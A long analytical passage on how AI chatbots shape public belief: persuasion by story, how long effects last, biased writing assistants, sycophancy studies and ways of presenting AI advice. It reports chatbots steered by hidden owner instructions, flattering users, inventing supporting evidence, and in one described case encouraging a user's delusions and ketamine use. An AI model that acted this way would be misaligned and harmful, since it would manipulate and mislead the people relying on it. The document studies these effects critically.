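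The language models also persuaded people largely with new information, which model persuasion does not provide. If a new fact about hospital waiting times pushes nearly everyone in the same direction, the message doesn't need to be tailored to each listener. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain from tailoring as a sign that people respond to political messages in fairly similar ways.

Costello and colleagues did find large differences in how easily people changed their minds. Arguing for a theory rather than against it shifted belief by an estimated 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of people and 39.1 points in the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, and frequent users of AI changed theirs less. A persuader could use these differences to choose whom to approach, but tailoring the story to each person helps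 only if different stories work best on different people.

Researchers could test the theory directly by giving everyone the same facts and asking each person how probable those facts would be if the claim were true and if it were false. They could then compare an interpretation tailored to each person's answers with the best single interpretation for the whole group. The theory predicts that tailoring will help only in groups whose members, like Pat and Oscar, differ in both their prior beliefs and their defaults.

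## What the theory predicts when a few AI systems explain the world

The experiments on conversation measured what happens when one person talks to one chatbot. The theory of model persuasion makes some predictions about what happens to public opinion when millions of people get their explanations of the same events from the same few AI systems. But Schwartzstein and Sunderam wrote about brokers, lawyers and politicians, so applying their results to chatbots is an extrapolation.

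### Whether the system has an aim

In the theory, a speaker chooses the interpretation that best serves his aim. A chatbot can fit this description without having intentions, but only if it favours stories that push listeners in a consistent direction.

An owner can use hidden instructions to choose which way a system pushes users' beliefs, much as Costello and colleagues did when they told language models to argue for conspiracy theories. When a system is trained for approval, the effect depends on what users prefer. If they prefer replies that agree with them, the system will push each user towards what that user already hopes is true. If they prefer the explanation that best accounts for the facts, training will select one that makes the facts look inevitable, and each user's belief will stay where it was before they learned the facts.

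A system with neither kind of aim still gives explanations, probably ones common in the text it learned from. Listeners will accept those that fit well enough and may end up badly wrong, but the theory gives no reason to expect errors in one direction more than the other.

### Four kinds of narrator

Suppose a country bans phones in schools, and over the next year pupils report more bullying. Before the ban, the public thought it had a 50% chance of reducing bullying. By default, people think reports would rise with probability 0.5 if the ban works and 0.75 if it doesn't. The fit of this default interpretation is the overall probability it gives to a rise in reports, which is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. Without any AI, people's belief that the ban works therefore falls to 0.25 ÷ 0.625 = 40%. The limit on persuasion is the prior belief divided by the fit of the default. Here it is 0.5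 ÷ 0.625 = 80%, both for the conclusion that the ban works and for the conclusion that it doesn't.

If everyone asks a single chatbot whose owner favours the ban, the chatbot can say that children without phones talk to their teachers more, so reports always rise when a ban works and rise only a quarter of the time when it fails. This story fits as well as the default one, and it raises belief that the ban works to 80%. If the owner opposes the ban, the chatbot can say that bullying has moved to the playground, which reverses the probabilities and lowers belief to 20%.

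Now suppose two chatbots have opposed owners and everyone consults both. As in the back pain example, the contest ends with a story that fits the data perfectly. Here, the story is that reports always rise after a change in school rules because teachers start asking about bullying. Belief returns to 50%, and the public learns nothing from the reports. This happens only if the same people hear both sides. If half the public uses only one chatbot and the rest use only the other, the first group ends up at 80% and the second at 20%.

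Several chatbots that learned from similar text may tell the same story without having any aim. Suppose their story is that reports rise with probability 0.9 if the ban works and 0.5 if it fails. This story has a fit of 0.7, so people accept it, and their belief that the ban works rises to 64%. Asking a second chatbot doesn't change that belief, because listeners in the theory compare stories and don't count how many speakers tell each one. Real people might treat the agreement as confirmation. Someone who averaged interpretations, weighting each by its fit and counting each chatbot separately, would reach 53% after hearing one chatbot and 59% after three.

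A chatbot may tell each user in private what that user wants to hear. If half the public hopes the ban works and half hopes it fails, the first half can come to believe the ban has an 80% chance of working, and the second half a 20% chance.

| Who explains the rise in reports | Fit of the accepted story | Belief that the ban works |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.625 | 40% |
| One chatbot that favours the ban | 0.625 | 80% |
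| One chatbot that opposes it | 0.625 | 20% |
| Two opposed chatbots, both heard by everyone | 1 | 50% |
| Several chatbots with the same story and no aim | 0.7 | 64% |
| One chatbot that agrees with each user | 0.625 | 80% for half, 20% for half |

The average belief is 50% both when everyone hears two opposed chatbots and when one chatbot agrees with each user. A poll that reported only the average would not show that, in the second case, the two halves of the public are 60 points apart.

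Unlike Pat and Oscar, everyone here starts with the same prior and default. Private messages still matter, because the chatbot pushes different users towards different conclusions.

The 80% and 20% figures are limits for people willing to consider any story at all, rather than forecasts. Conversations in Hackenburg's experiments moved people's agreement by only about 10 points, whereas the chatbot that favours the ban moves belief by 40.

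Telling people what they want to hear may also be easier than the theory implies. In the framework of *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), people's hopes distort how well each interpretation seems to fit, so they may choose one that fits worse. A preregistered experiment with 1,523 people in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) provides weak evidence for this. People shifted their views less when a language model argued against their party, but this reversed the pilot study's result and remained significant after correction for multiple tests only in the pooled data.

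People may abandon their private stories after hearing other people's. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2022), in *Shared Models in Networks, Organizations, and Groups*, study people who exchange interpretations and adopt the one in their network that best fits the facts. In many kinds of network, this brings beliefs closer to where they were before the facts came in. If both halves of the public heard the story that reports always rise after a change in rules, everyone would return to 50%. The gap would close, but again people would learn nothing from the reports.

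### When yesterday's story becomes the default

Someone who accepts a chatbot's story may later use it as their own interpretation. To persuade them, a rival story then has to fit the facts at least as well. Suppose the public has adopted the chatbots' shared story about the phone ban, which has a fit of 0.7. The original interpretation has a fit of only 0.625, so it can't win people back, even if it is true. An opponent of the ban, who could once have lowered belief to 20%, can now get it no lower than 29%.

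A story that becomes the default is therefore hard to replace if it fits the facts well, even if it did little to change people's minds. Once people accept that reports always rise after a change in rules, no other story about the same facts can move their belief from 50%. The story that raised belief to 80% is easier to replace, because it fits the facts no better than the interpretation it replaced.

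New facts can lead people back to the original interpretation, but only if somebody remembers it and brings it up again. Suppose reports fall in the second year, and each year's result depends only on whether the ban works. The two-year record then has a probability of 0.17 under the chatbots' story and 0.22 under the original interpretation. The original now fits better, and people who return to it will be 57% confident that the ban works, while those who keep the chatbots' story will be 26% confident.

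A persuader can even benefit from a story that new facts refute. Schwartzstein and Sunderam imagine an entrepreneur whose first startup has failed. His backer tells an investor a story in which a second failure is impossible. If the second startup also fails, the investor has no explanation left and will accept any replacement, so the backer can raise the investor's estimate of the third startup's chances to 100%. If the backer had waited until after both failures to tell a story, he could have raised the estimate only to 83%. The correct estimate after two failures is 25%. Telling the early story leaves the backer worse off if the second startup succeeds, because the investor's estimate is then 75% instead of 92%, but better off on average.

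A chatbot that offers a new explanation for each day's news might have a similar effect without anyone planning it, but its explanations would have to lean the same way over time, which again requires an aim.

Speaking first can also help if the belief a story produces becomes the listener's new starting point. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show this with a jury that hears the prosecution before the defence. Suppose jurors think there is a 40% chance the defendant is guilty and will convict above 50%. The evidence comes in two halves, each with a probability of 0.5 under the jurors' default. After the first half, the prosecutor can double their belief in guilt to 80%. After the second, the defence can double their belief in innocence from 20% to 40%. That leaves guilt at 60%, so the jurors convict. If they had heard both lawyers together, they would have stayed at 40% and acquitted.

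Schwartzstein and Sunderam call splitting the evidence "contrived", but this may be more realistic for news than for trials, because a person who asks a chatbot about each event as it happens will often hear its account before anyone else's.

### An AI that learns from the beliefs it shapes

A chatbot's explanations can also end up in the text that later systems learn from. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse this loop in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, using a theory that involves no persuasion. Each person starts with some imperfect evidence and repeatedly averages their belief with other people's. An AI system forms its own average of everyone's beliefs, giving some people more weight than others, and people mix its answer into their own beliefs. Eventually everyone agrees. Acemoglu and colleagues compare that consensus with the plain average of everyone's initial evidence.

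Suppose 80% of people belong to a majority group and give 95% of their attention to each other, while the minority give 60% of theirs to their own group. If people only talk among themselves, the majority's evidence ends up with 89% of the influence, more than its fair share of 80%. Now suppose an AI system supplies a fifth of everyone's information and moves halfway towards current opinion in each round. The majority's influence falls to 85% if the system weights the two groups by size, but rises to 91% if it gives the majority 95% of the weight.

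A designer could therefore improve the consensus by choosing the right weights, but would need to know who listens to whom and who uses the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some range of weights improves the consensus across many possible societies if the AI updates slowly enough. No such range exists if it updates too quickly, because it keeps learning from opinions it has just influenced. They also find that replacing several specialised systems, each trained on a local or topical group, with one general system leaves people worse informed about at least one topic.

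Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask when errors in such a loop grow. In simplified form, their equations are

society's next error = (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α × society's error + μ × AI's error]

AI's next error = γ × AI's error + (1 − γ) × society's error.

Here δ is the share of error that people correct or forget, μ is the share of information that comes from AI, α is the factor by which errors grow or shrink as people pass them on, and γ is the share of older data in the AI's training. Before any filtering of AI content, errors die out if (1 − δ) × (μ + (1 − μ) × α) is below 1.

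Bos and Bosi warn that small errors can grow until collective knowledge deteriorates, but in these equations that happens only if people magnify errors when they pass them on (α above 1). In that case, a larger share of AI information makes it easier for errors to die out, because AI replaces some of the human conversation that magnifies them.

In these equations, AI can make errors last much longer. Suppose people correct 20% of errors in each round, and α is 0.9. Without AI, errors halve in about two rounds. If AI supplies half of people's information and 90% of its training data is old, errors eventually take about twenty rounds to halve. A false story could survive this way without anyone promoting it.

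### When people stop finding things out

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model how accurate AI advice can erode general knowledge. They assume that a person who studies a problem learns something about her own case and also adds a little to general knowledge. For example, an investor who works out what to do with her savings also learns how bonds work. If an AI system tells her what to buy, she makes a good decision without learning this. Everyone else loses her small contribution to general knowledge, which she had no reason to consider.

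When people readily cut back their efforts and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge can shrink until none is left, so a more accurate system can leave people worse off. Better ways of pooling what humans discover always help. A summary from the MIT Stone Center describes a policy that follows from this theory: a temporary moratorium on AI agents, then a permanent cap on their accuracy. Such a cap would make little sense as a defence against false stories, which are a different problem.

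The evidence for such a collapse is limited. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, points to a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, but argues that collapse is not inevitable. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the theory never overlap, and argues that letting them overlap would change its main results.

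The two theories may still connect. People who know less will often have a default interpretation that fits the facts less well, which leaves more room for persuasion. If the public's interpretation of the phone ban had a fit of 0.55 instead of 0.625, a persuader could raise belief to 91% instead of 80%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider listeners who have no idea how to read the facts, such as patients looking at medical test results, and assume that they will accept almost any story. None of these papers combines the two effects.

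### Why a billion users are not a billion converts

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, which is about one in seven people in the world if each user is a different person. OpenAI can reach them without persuading newspaper or broadcast editors in each country, and a single change to its system can alter the explanations they all receive.

But a count of users doesn't show what they asked or what they believed afterwards. Suppose 1% of the 1.2 billion users ask about school phone bans, half of those accept the chatbot's story, and their belief in it rises by 40 points. Those 6 million people could matter in a close vote if they lived in one country, but the average shift across all users would be only 0.2 points.

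The number of AI companies can be a poor guide to how many interpretations the public hears, because ten chatbots may all tell the same story and a single chatbot that flatters its users can spread many. Researchers would have to count the different stories people hear about the same event, and how many people hear more than one, to apply the theory.

### What users can do

Users can ask a chatbot for a rival story and get one in seconds. This may matter because people find it hard to come up with one themselves. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, treats persuasion as choosing which facts to mention so that the listener's belief passes some target. Thirty facts can be selected in more than a billion ways, but checking whether a given selection works takes a single calculation. Wojtowicz argues that finding a persuasive selection belongs to a class of problems with no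 known method that is fast in every case. This would help explain why people accept other people's stories instead of making up their own.

Wojtowicz's published proof has a gap. It converts persuasion into a puzzle about covering a set with pieces that don't overlap, but requires only that no element belong to every piece. The pieces {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} meet that requirement although every pair overlaps. The conclusion still holds, because a proof based on a related puzzle, in which the pieces may overlap but their number is limited, reaches the same result. That result describes the worst case, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is often easy. Checking also shows only whether the chosen facts support the claim, not whether the speaker left out others that would undermine it.

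When a user asks the AI for a rival story, the effect is closer to having two opposed narrators than one. In the phone example, that could bring her from 80% back to 50%, which is nearer to the 40% she would have reached alone but still doesn't reflect the evidence. She also needs a reason to ask, and a story that fits well removes the puzzle that might have given her one.

Other sources help most when they supply facts that people can interpret in only one way. If the country had chosen at random which schools would ban phones first, and researchers had observed bullying directly, it would be much harder for a chatbot to explain the results away. Another opinion about the rise in reports would only give people one more interpretation to compare.

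People also learn from outcomes, but only when they can see them. A man whose treatment fails will notice that his back still hurts, whereas the public never sees what would have happened in the same schools without the ban. Even when new facts contradict a story, a chatbot can supply another that accounts for them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that if a persuader cannot revise his story after new facts arrive, the listener can in effect test it. A user could get the same protection by saving the chatbot's first explanation and comparing it with what happens next.

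The kind of distrust Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe works only if the listener knows what the speaker wants. Users may not know what a chatbot's owner wants, and a chatbot that agrees with each user will not seem to serve anyone else's interests.

People may not judge stories by how well they fit the data. Burkovskaya and Starkov note that existing research has not explored whether people choose the interpretation that fits best or accept only one that the data identify as true. Someone who followed the stricter rule would accept neither side's story about the phone ban, because the rise in reports cannot show which is right.

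## Evidence on lasting and population-wide changes in belief

Most experiments so far have measured what people believed within minutes of reading or hearing an AI's explanation. People can change an answer without changing how they understand the world, so predictions about public opinion need stronger evidence.

Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman that banning phones in schools reduces bullying. Four signs would suggest that it has changed her understanding of how schools work, and not just her answer to one question. First, she still believes the claim months later. Second, her views on related questions change too, such as whether phones distract pupils in class. Third, she makes different predictions or choices, perhaps by voting for a candidate who supports a ban. Fourth, the same thing happens to people who use chatbots in ordinary life, outside any experiment. All four signs can appear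 whether the belief is true or false.

### How long the effects last

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. According to Nieman Lab, the conversations reduced belief by 20% on average, and the effect lasted undiminished for at least two months. A 20% reduction would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so many participants presumably still leaned towards their theory.

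Costello, Pennycook and Rand also report that people became less inclined to believe unrelated conspiracy theories and changed what they intended to do about such theories. Their study provides good evidence that the effect lasted and some evidence that it spread to other beliefs. Its evidence about behavior is weaker, because people don't always do what they intend.

The spread to general conspiracy belief looks smaller in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), which includes an experiment on theories about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. About a month after talking with an AI that argued against such theories, people scored 3.3 points lower than a control group on a 100-point measure of general conspiracy belief. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 6.6 points, so the effect is only just statistically distinguishable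 from zero.

The researchers also asked about other specific theories, and split the conversation's effect into a part that came through people's immediate change of mind and a remainder. The first part lowered belief in other popular theories by 1.2 points and in theories about a shooting at a Latter-day Saints church by 0.8. The remainder lowered belief in the popular theories by another 1.3 points and raised belief in the shooting theories by 0.6, but neither change was statistically significant. In total, the conversation lowered belief in the popular theories by about 2.5 points and barely changed belief in the shooting theories, which fell by about 0.2.

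Effects on policy opinions faded much more. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their comparison of AI with debaters and other human persuaders. Five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated the same policy positions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

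Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting months is unlikely to come from people answering carelessly or telling researchers what they wanted to hear. That seems right, but by then about six-sevenths of the AI's effect had gone. Straight after the conversations, AI had also raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible £1, but the researchers could no longer detect any effect when people faced a new decision about donating roughly four and a half months later.

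It is hard to say why the changes in belief about conspiracy theories lasted better. Hackenburg's team waited much longer to follow up, and might have found a large effect at two months. The topics also differ. Someone who learns a fact that rules out a conspiracy theory may remember it, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about policy.

These follow-ups mostly measure the remaining effect of a single conversation on a topic, but people can ask a chatbot about the same subject every week. If five conversations each had a remaining effect of 1.9 points and these effects added up, they would shift an opinion by 9.5 points. They might not add up, since later conversations may only repeat earlier ones.

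There is less evidence on how long false persuasion lasts. Before each session ended, Costello and colleagues corrected everyone they had misled, so their 2026 experiments can't show whether the false beliefs would have lasted. An exploratory analysis found that when the AI argued for one conspiracy theory, belief also rose in others it had not discussed, so false persuasion can spread, at least briefly. Some of the claims in Hackenburg's conversations were false, but the follow-up figures combine all the conversations, so they don't show how long the effect of the false claims lasted.

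### Opinions from a writing assistant

An AI system can influence people without arguing with them. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those who had a writing assistant that favoured one side were twice as likely as people writing without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly more likely to report the same opinion afterwards.

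The second result matters more, because a writer can accept a suggestion to save time without believing it. But someone who has just written a paragraph praising social media may say she likes it simply to be consistent.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the same idea with 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments, described in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. As people wrote about topics such as the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, and genetically modified organisms, an AI assistant suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position.

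The Transmitter reports that most participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards protected them. The point-by-point corrections in Costello's 2026 experiments worked better, perhaps because a general warning about bias gives people no reason to reject any particular sentence. People who thought the suggestions were balanced may also have assumed that the warning didn't apply to them.

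Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a biased assistant with enough users could sway a whole population. In the experiments, a biased assistant did shift its users' attitudes, which is the first step toward such an effect. But a survey taken after a writing task can't show whether the change lasts, and the assistants people use in ordinary life may not consistently favor one side.

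### Chatbots that keep agreeing

A writing assistant with a fixed bias pushes everyone the same way, while a sycophantic chatbot supports whatever each user already thinks. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested how such support affects people's ability to discover something new. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, people stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right. After each of the first two rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that was supposed to follow the rule.

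The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but a natural first guess is that the numbers go up by two. The sequence 8-10-12 fits both rules, so it can't show that the guess is wrong, but 2-8-14 can because its numbers are all even and don't go up by two.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
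| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

When the chatbot had no instructions on how to choose sequences, it had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People became slightly more confident, although only 5.9% found the rule. Those who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find it. They also became far less confident, which was reasonable because most were still wrong.

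Because the experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, it shows that the ordinary chatbot was less helpful than random evidence, but not that it was worse than no help. More people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating, which makes the comparison of confidence less reliable. The task was also abstract and took about five minutes, and participants had no reason to be attached to their guesses about numbers.

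Other experiments used topics closer to everyday life. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues, in which brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and said they were more willing to use the chatbot again. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

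Bo and colleagues came closer to measuring people's mental models in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025). They quizzed novices on their understanding of a subject before and after they used a chatbot to solve problems. More wrong beliefs became neutral or correct with the less sycophantic of two chatbots (p = 0.005). As with Fan's trust ratings, the p-value probably overstates the certainty, because each person gave several answers.

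Studies of repeated use come closer to how people use chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic chatbot made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying. This shows a change in ordinary life after weeks of use, but it concerns people's relationships and doesn't show that their beliefs became less accurate.

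### How a user who reasons correctly can be misled

Sycophancy can mislead even someone who weighs every piece of evidence correctly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows this with simulated conversations in which a user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In each round, she states a view, and the more she believes a view, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot then finds two pieces of evidence and tells her about one.

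Each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of suggesting that vaccines are safe if they are safe, and a 40% chance if they are dangerous. An impartial chatbot picks a piece at random. A sycophantic one picks whichever piece supports the view the user has just stated, or makes something up. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Suppose vaccines are safe, and the chatbot is always sycophantic but never lies. When the user says they are dangerous, the chatbot has a true piece of evidence to support her unless both pieces suggest safety, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. It therefore supports her false view in 64% of such rounds, whereas an impartial chatbot would do so in 40%. When she says vaccines are safe, it supports her 84% of the time. If p is her belief that vaccines are dangerous, the average balance of evidence for danger over evidence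 for safety in each round is

p × (0.64 − 0.36) + (1 − p) × (0.16 − 0.84) = 0.96p − 0.68.

When p is above about 0.71, the balance is positive, which means the chatbot's true statements will, on average, make her still more certain of something false. At p = 0.5, the balance is −0.2, the same as with an impartial chatbot. The problem starts when the first few pieces of evidence happen to point the wrong way, because the chatbot then begins to support her mistaken belief.

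Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how often a simulated user who began 50% sure of a false view became at least 99% sure of it. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened about half the time with one that was always sycophantic and could invent evidence. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, it happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Preventing the chatbot from lying made this less common but did not eliminate it.

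The researchers also simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often from its replies. She did much better, but a chatbot that could invent evidence still misled her more often than an impartial one when between 10% and 50% of its replies were sycophantic. At higher percentages, she recognized the sycophancy from the constant agreement and stopped trusting the chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth misled her more often than the one that invented evidence, probably because its selective replies looked more like honest ones.

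In these simulations, the user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. If she also saw one randomly chosen piece of true evidence from another source in each round, the point at which her error reinforces itself would rise from 71% to 92%. Other sources should therefore protect people considerably, as long as people keep using them.

Some real cases resemble the simulations. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He cut ties with his family and, on the chatbot's advice, took more ketamine. He came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him, but his delusions continued. A group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people confident of outlandish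 beliefs.

These cases happened outside the laboratory and involved changes in behavior, which the experiments rarely show. But they are a collection of cases with no comparison group, so they can't show how common the problem is or how many of these people would have developed delusions anyway.

### Following a change across linked beliefs

A person who adopts a new picture of the world should change several beliefs together. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a system that records a person's belief after every message. In one experiment, GPT-5 argued with 84 people about whether social media are making people stupid. The participants also rated related beliefs before and after the conversation.

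Moore and colleagues sorted the 84 people into two groups by how their beliefs moved. One group of 44 hardly changed. The other 40 moved about eleven times as far on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partly back, so some of the effect had worn off before the conversation ended. The split is partly a product of the method, which divides people into as many groups as the researchers choose.

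The researchers used the ratings of related beliefs mainly to test a simulated listener, not to measure how far persuasion spreads in people. The listener is a network of linked beliefs. Suppose the claim about social media has an 80% chance of being true in this network if short videos reduce people's attention spans, and a 40% chance if they don't. If the network's probability that short videos reduce attention spans rises from 50% to 70%, its probability for the claim rises from 60% to 68%.

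To test whether real people change their minds in this way, Moore and colleagues gave the simulated listener a real person's starting beliefs, then compared the final beliefs of the two. The simulation's average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the person's final beliefs from those of someone with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151, and two language models told to play the listener had errors of about 0.145. These differences are too small to show which method is best, and the test covered only one claim.

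The network's links also stay fixed during a conversation, although a new causal story would often add, remove or reverse one. For example, someone who believed that short videos cause short attention spans might come to think that people with short attention spans seek out short videos. Moore and colleagues suggest that future work let the links change and measure how long changes in belief last.

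Simulated listeners are much cheaper than surveys for research on whole populations, but if a simulated public made of language models came to agree with a chatbot, that would be little evidence of what real people would do. Language models playing listeners shifted their beliefs more when a crude persuader simply repeated that the claim was true or false than when GPT-5 gave them arguments. The network shifted less in response to repetition than to arguments, as a sensible person would.

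### Whether people's views are becoming more alike

None of the studies described here follows ordinary users over time to see whether their views converge. Williams-Ceci's experiments come closest. They found that a biased assistant moved participants' views in the direction of its bias, but they did not measure this effect in the wider population.

Average opinion can shift a lot without people's opinions converging. Suppose one person rates a policy at 20 out of 100 and another at 70. If a chatbot raises both ratings by 5 points, the average rises but the gap between them stays at 50. If it instead moves each rating a tenth of the way towards 80, the ratings become 26 and 71, and the gap shrinks to 45. To detect convergence, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly, including people who use different chatbots or none, and measure how widely opinions vary as well as the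 average.

Sycophancy could instead divide people who start with the same opinion. Batista and Griffiths prove that if a chatbot only shows people examples that fit their current guess, the average belief in a population of ideal reasoners stays the same, while each person becomes more certain. For example, if everyone starts out 60% confident in one explanation and 40% in another, about 60% of them will end up nearly certain of the first and the rest nearly certain of the second, even though the chatbot has given them no new information about the truth.

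Researchers also can't judge what people believe just by reading what they post. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI. Another 11,091 people, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, found the writers more opinionated when they had used it. The writers objected to many of the ways AI changed how they came across, but still preferred the AI-assisted text. If many people write with AI, the public could seem to hold firmer opinions than it does, even if nobody has changed their mind.

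## Ways of showing and checking AI advice

The designers of an AI system can change how it presents answers, for example by delaying them, adding warnings or linking to sources. They could also try to teach users to check answers better. These measures often reduce how much wrong advice people follow, but so does anything that makes people distrust the system. Suppose a warning cuts the share of wrong advice people follow from 60% to 40%, and the share of correct advice they follow from 80% to 60%. Their discernment, the gap between the two shares, stays at 20 points. If each question has two possible answers and 70% of the advice is correct, their accuracy falls from 68% to 60%, because most of the additional advice they reject is correct. A measure succeeds only if it raises discernment enough to justify the time and effort it takes.

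### Thinking before seeing the advice

Some doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried the same idea with AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. In a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and so suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

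Some people saw this advice immediately. Others had to make a choice first, which they could then revise, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Choose first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right over all the meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
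| Made the AI's mistake when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once got only 8% of meals right, though they could have caught its mistakes in a few seconds by noticing that, say, the rice in the photograph was missing from its list. Making an answer easy to check doesn't help much if people don't check it. People who had to choose, wait or click before seeing the advice did better, but still did far worse on these meals than people with no AI.

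Getting 27% instead of 8% right on a quarter of the meals should have raised their overall accuracy by about five points, but it hardly improved. They must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they followed about 67% of its correct advice instead of 72%. If these averages are accurate, their discernment still improved, from about 8 points to 19.

Buçinca and colleagues combined the three designs in their main comparison and found no significant differences between them, so the experiment can't show that choosing first works by itself. People rated these designs as more complex to use (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). People who enjoy mental effort may also benefit more. When the AI was wrong, they improved from 2% to 11% on the full task, which included finding the best replacement. Others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.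 But both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient to remove.

More recent experiments suggest that answering first doesn't reliably stop people from accepting wrong advice. Danry's participants rated each headline before they saw the AI's verdict, and Cohen's students first attempted each shape puzzle alone, but both groups often went on to accept wrong advice. Making people wait before they answer may not prevent this either. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, explanations appeared word by word, and people could not answer until the text was complete, but they still seemed to follow wrong predictions more often when these came with explanations.

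### Warnings and highlighted words

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, compared ordinary advice from GPT-4o with three other ways of presenting it. Their 400 participants each answered two LSAT questions, saw advice that was right about half the time, and could then change their answers. One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. A second saw the same text followed by a reminder to verify the information. A third saw advice with highlighting on the words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability. The fourth read an argument for an answer that wasn't named, so they had to work out which answer it supported.

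The results cover only people whose first answer differed from the advice.

| | Switched to correct advice | Switched to wrong advice | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Everyone had answered before seeing the advice, yet the group with ordinary advice switched to more than half of the wrong answers in that advice. Some of their first answers were also wrong, so switching did not always replace a correct answer.

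Highlighting made people follow wrong advice much less often. They also followed correct advice less often, though that drop could be due to chance. One problem is that a word's probability is not the probability that a claim is true. A language model may assign similar probabilities to "shows" and "suggests" in a sentence that is certainly right, or a high probability to a false date. The participants did not know how the researchers had chosen which words to highlight, so the highlighting differed from the probabilities stated for each answer in Cohen's experiments.

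The reminder was a single sentence, the same under every answer, yet it was the only measure that significantly improved the ratio of correct to wrong advice people followed (p = 0.04). The evidence is fairly weak, because Bo and colleagues made 12 such comparisons across two tasks, and one result at that level would not be unusual even if none of the measures worked. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Marusich and colleagues cite the study as finding that persistent disclaimers tend to improve people's reliance, but the result comes from two LSAT questions, which is little evidence for such a general claim.

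A reminder may also stop working once people have seen it hundreds of times, as Bo and colleagues point out. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, warning people beforehand didn't protect them. A reminder attached to each answer may work better because people read it as they decide, but no experiment has compared the two.

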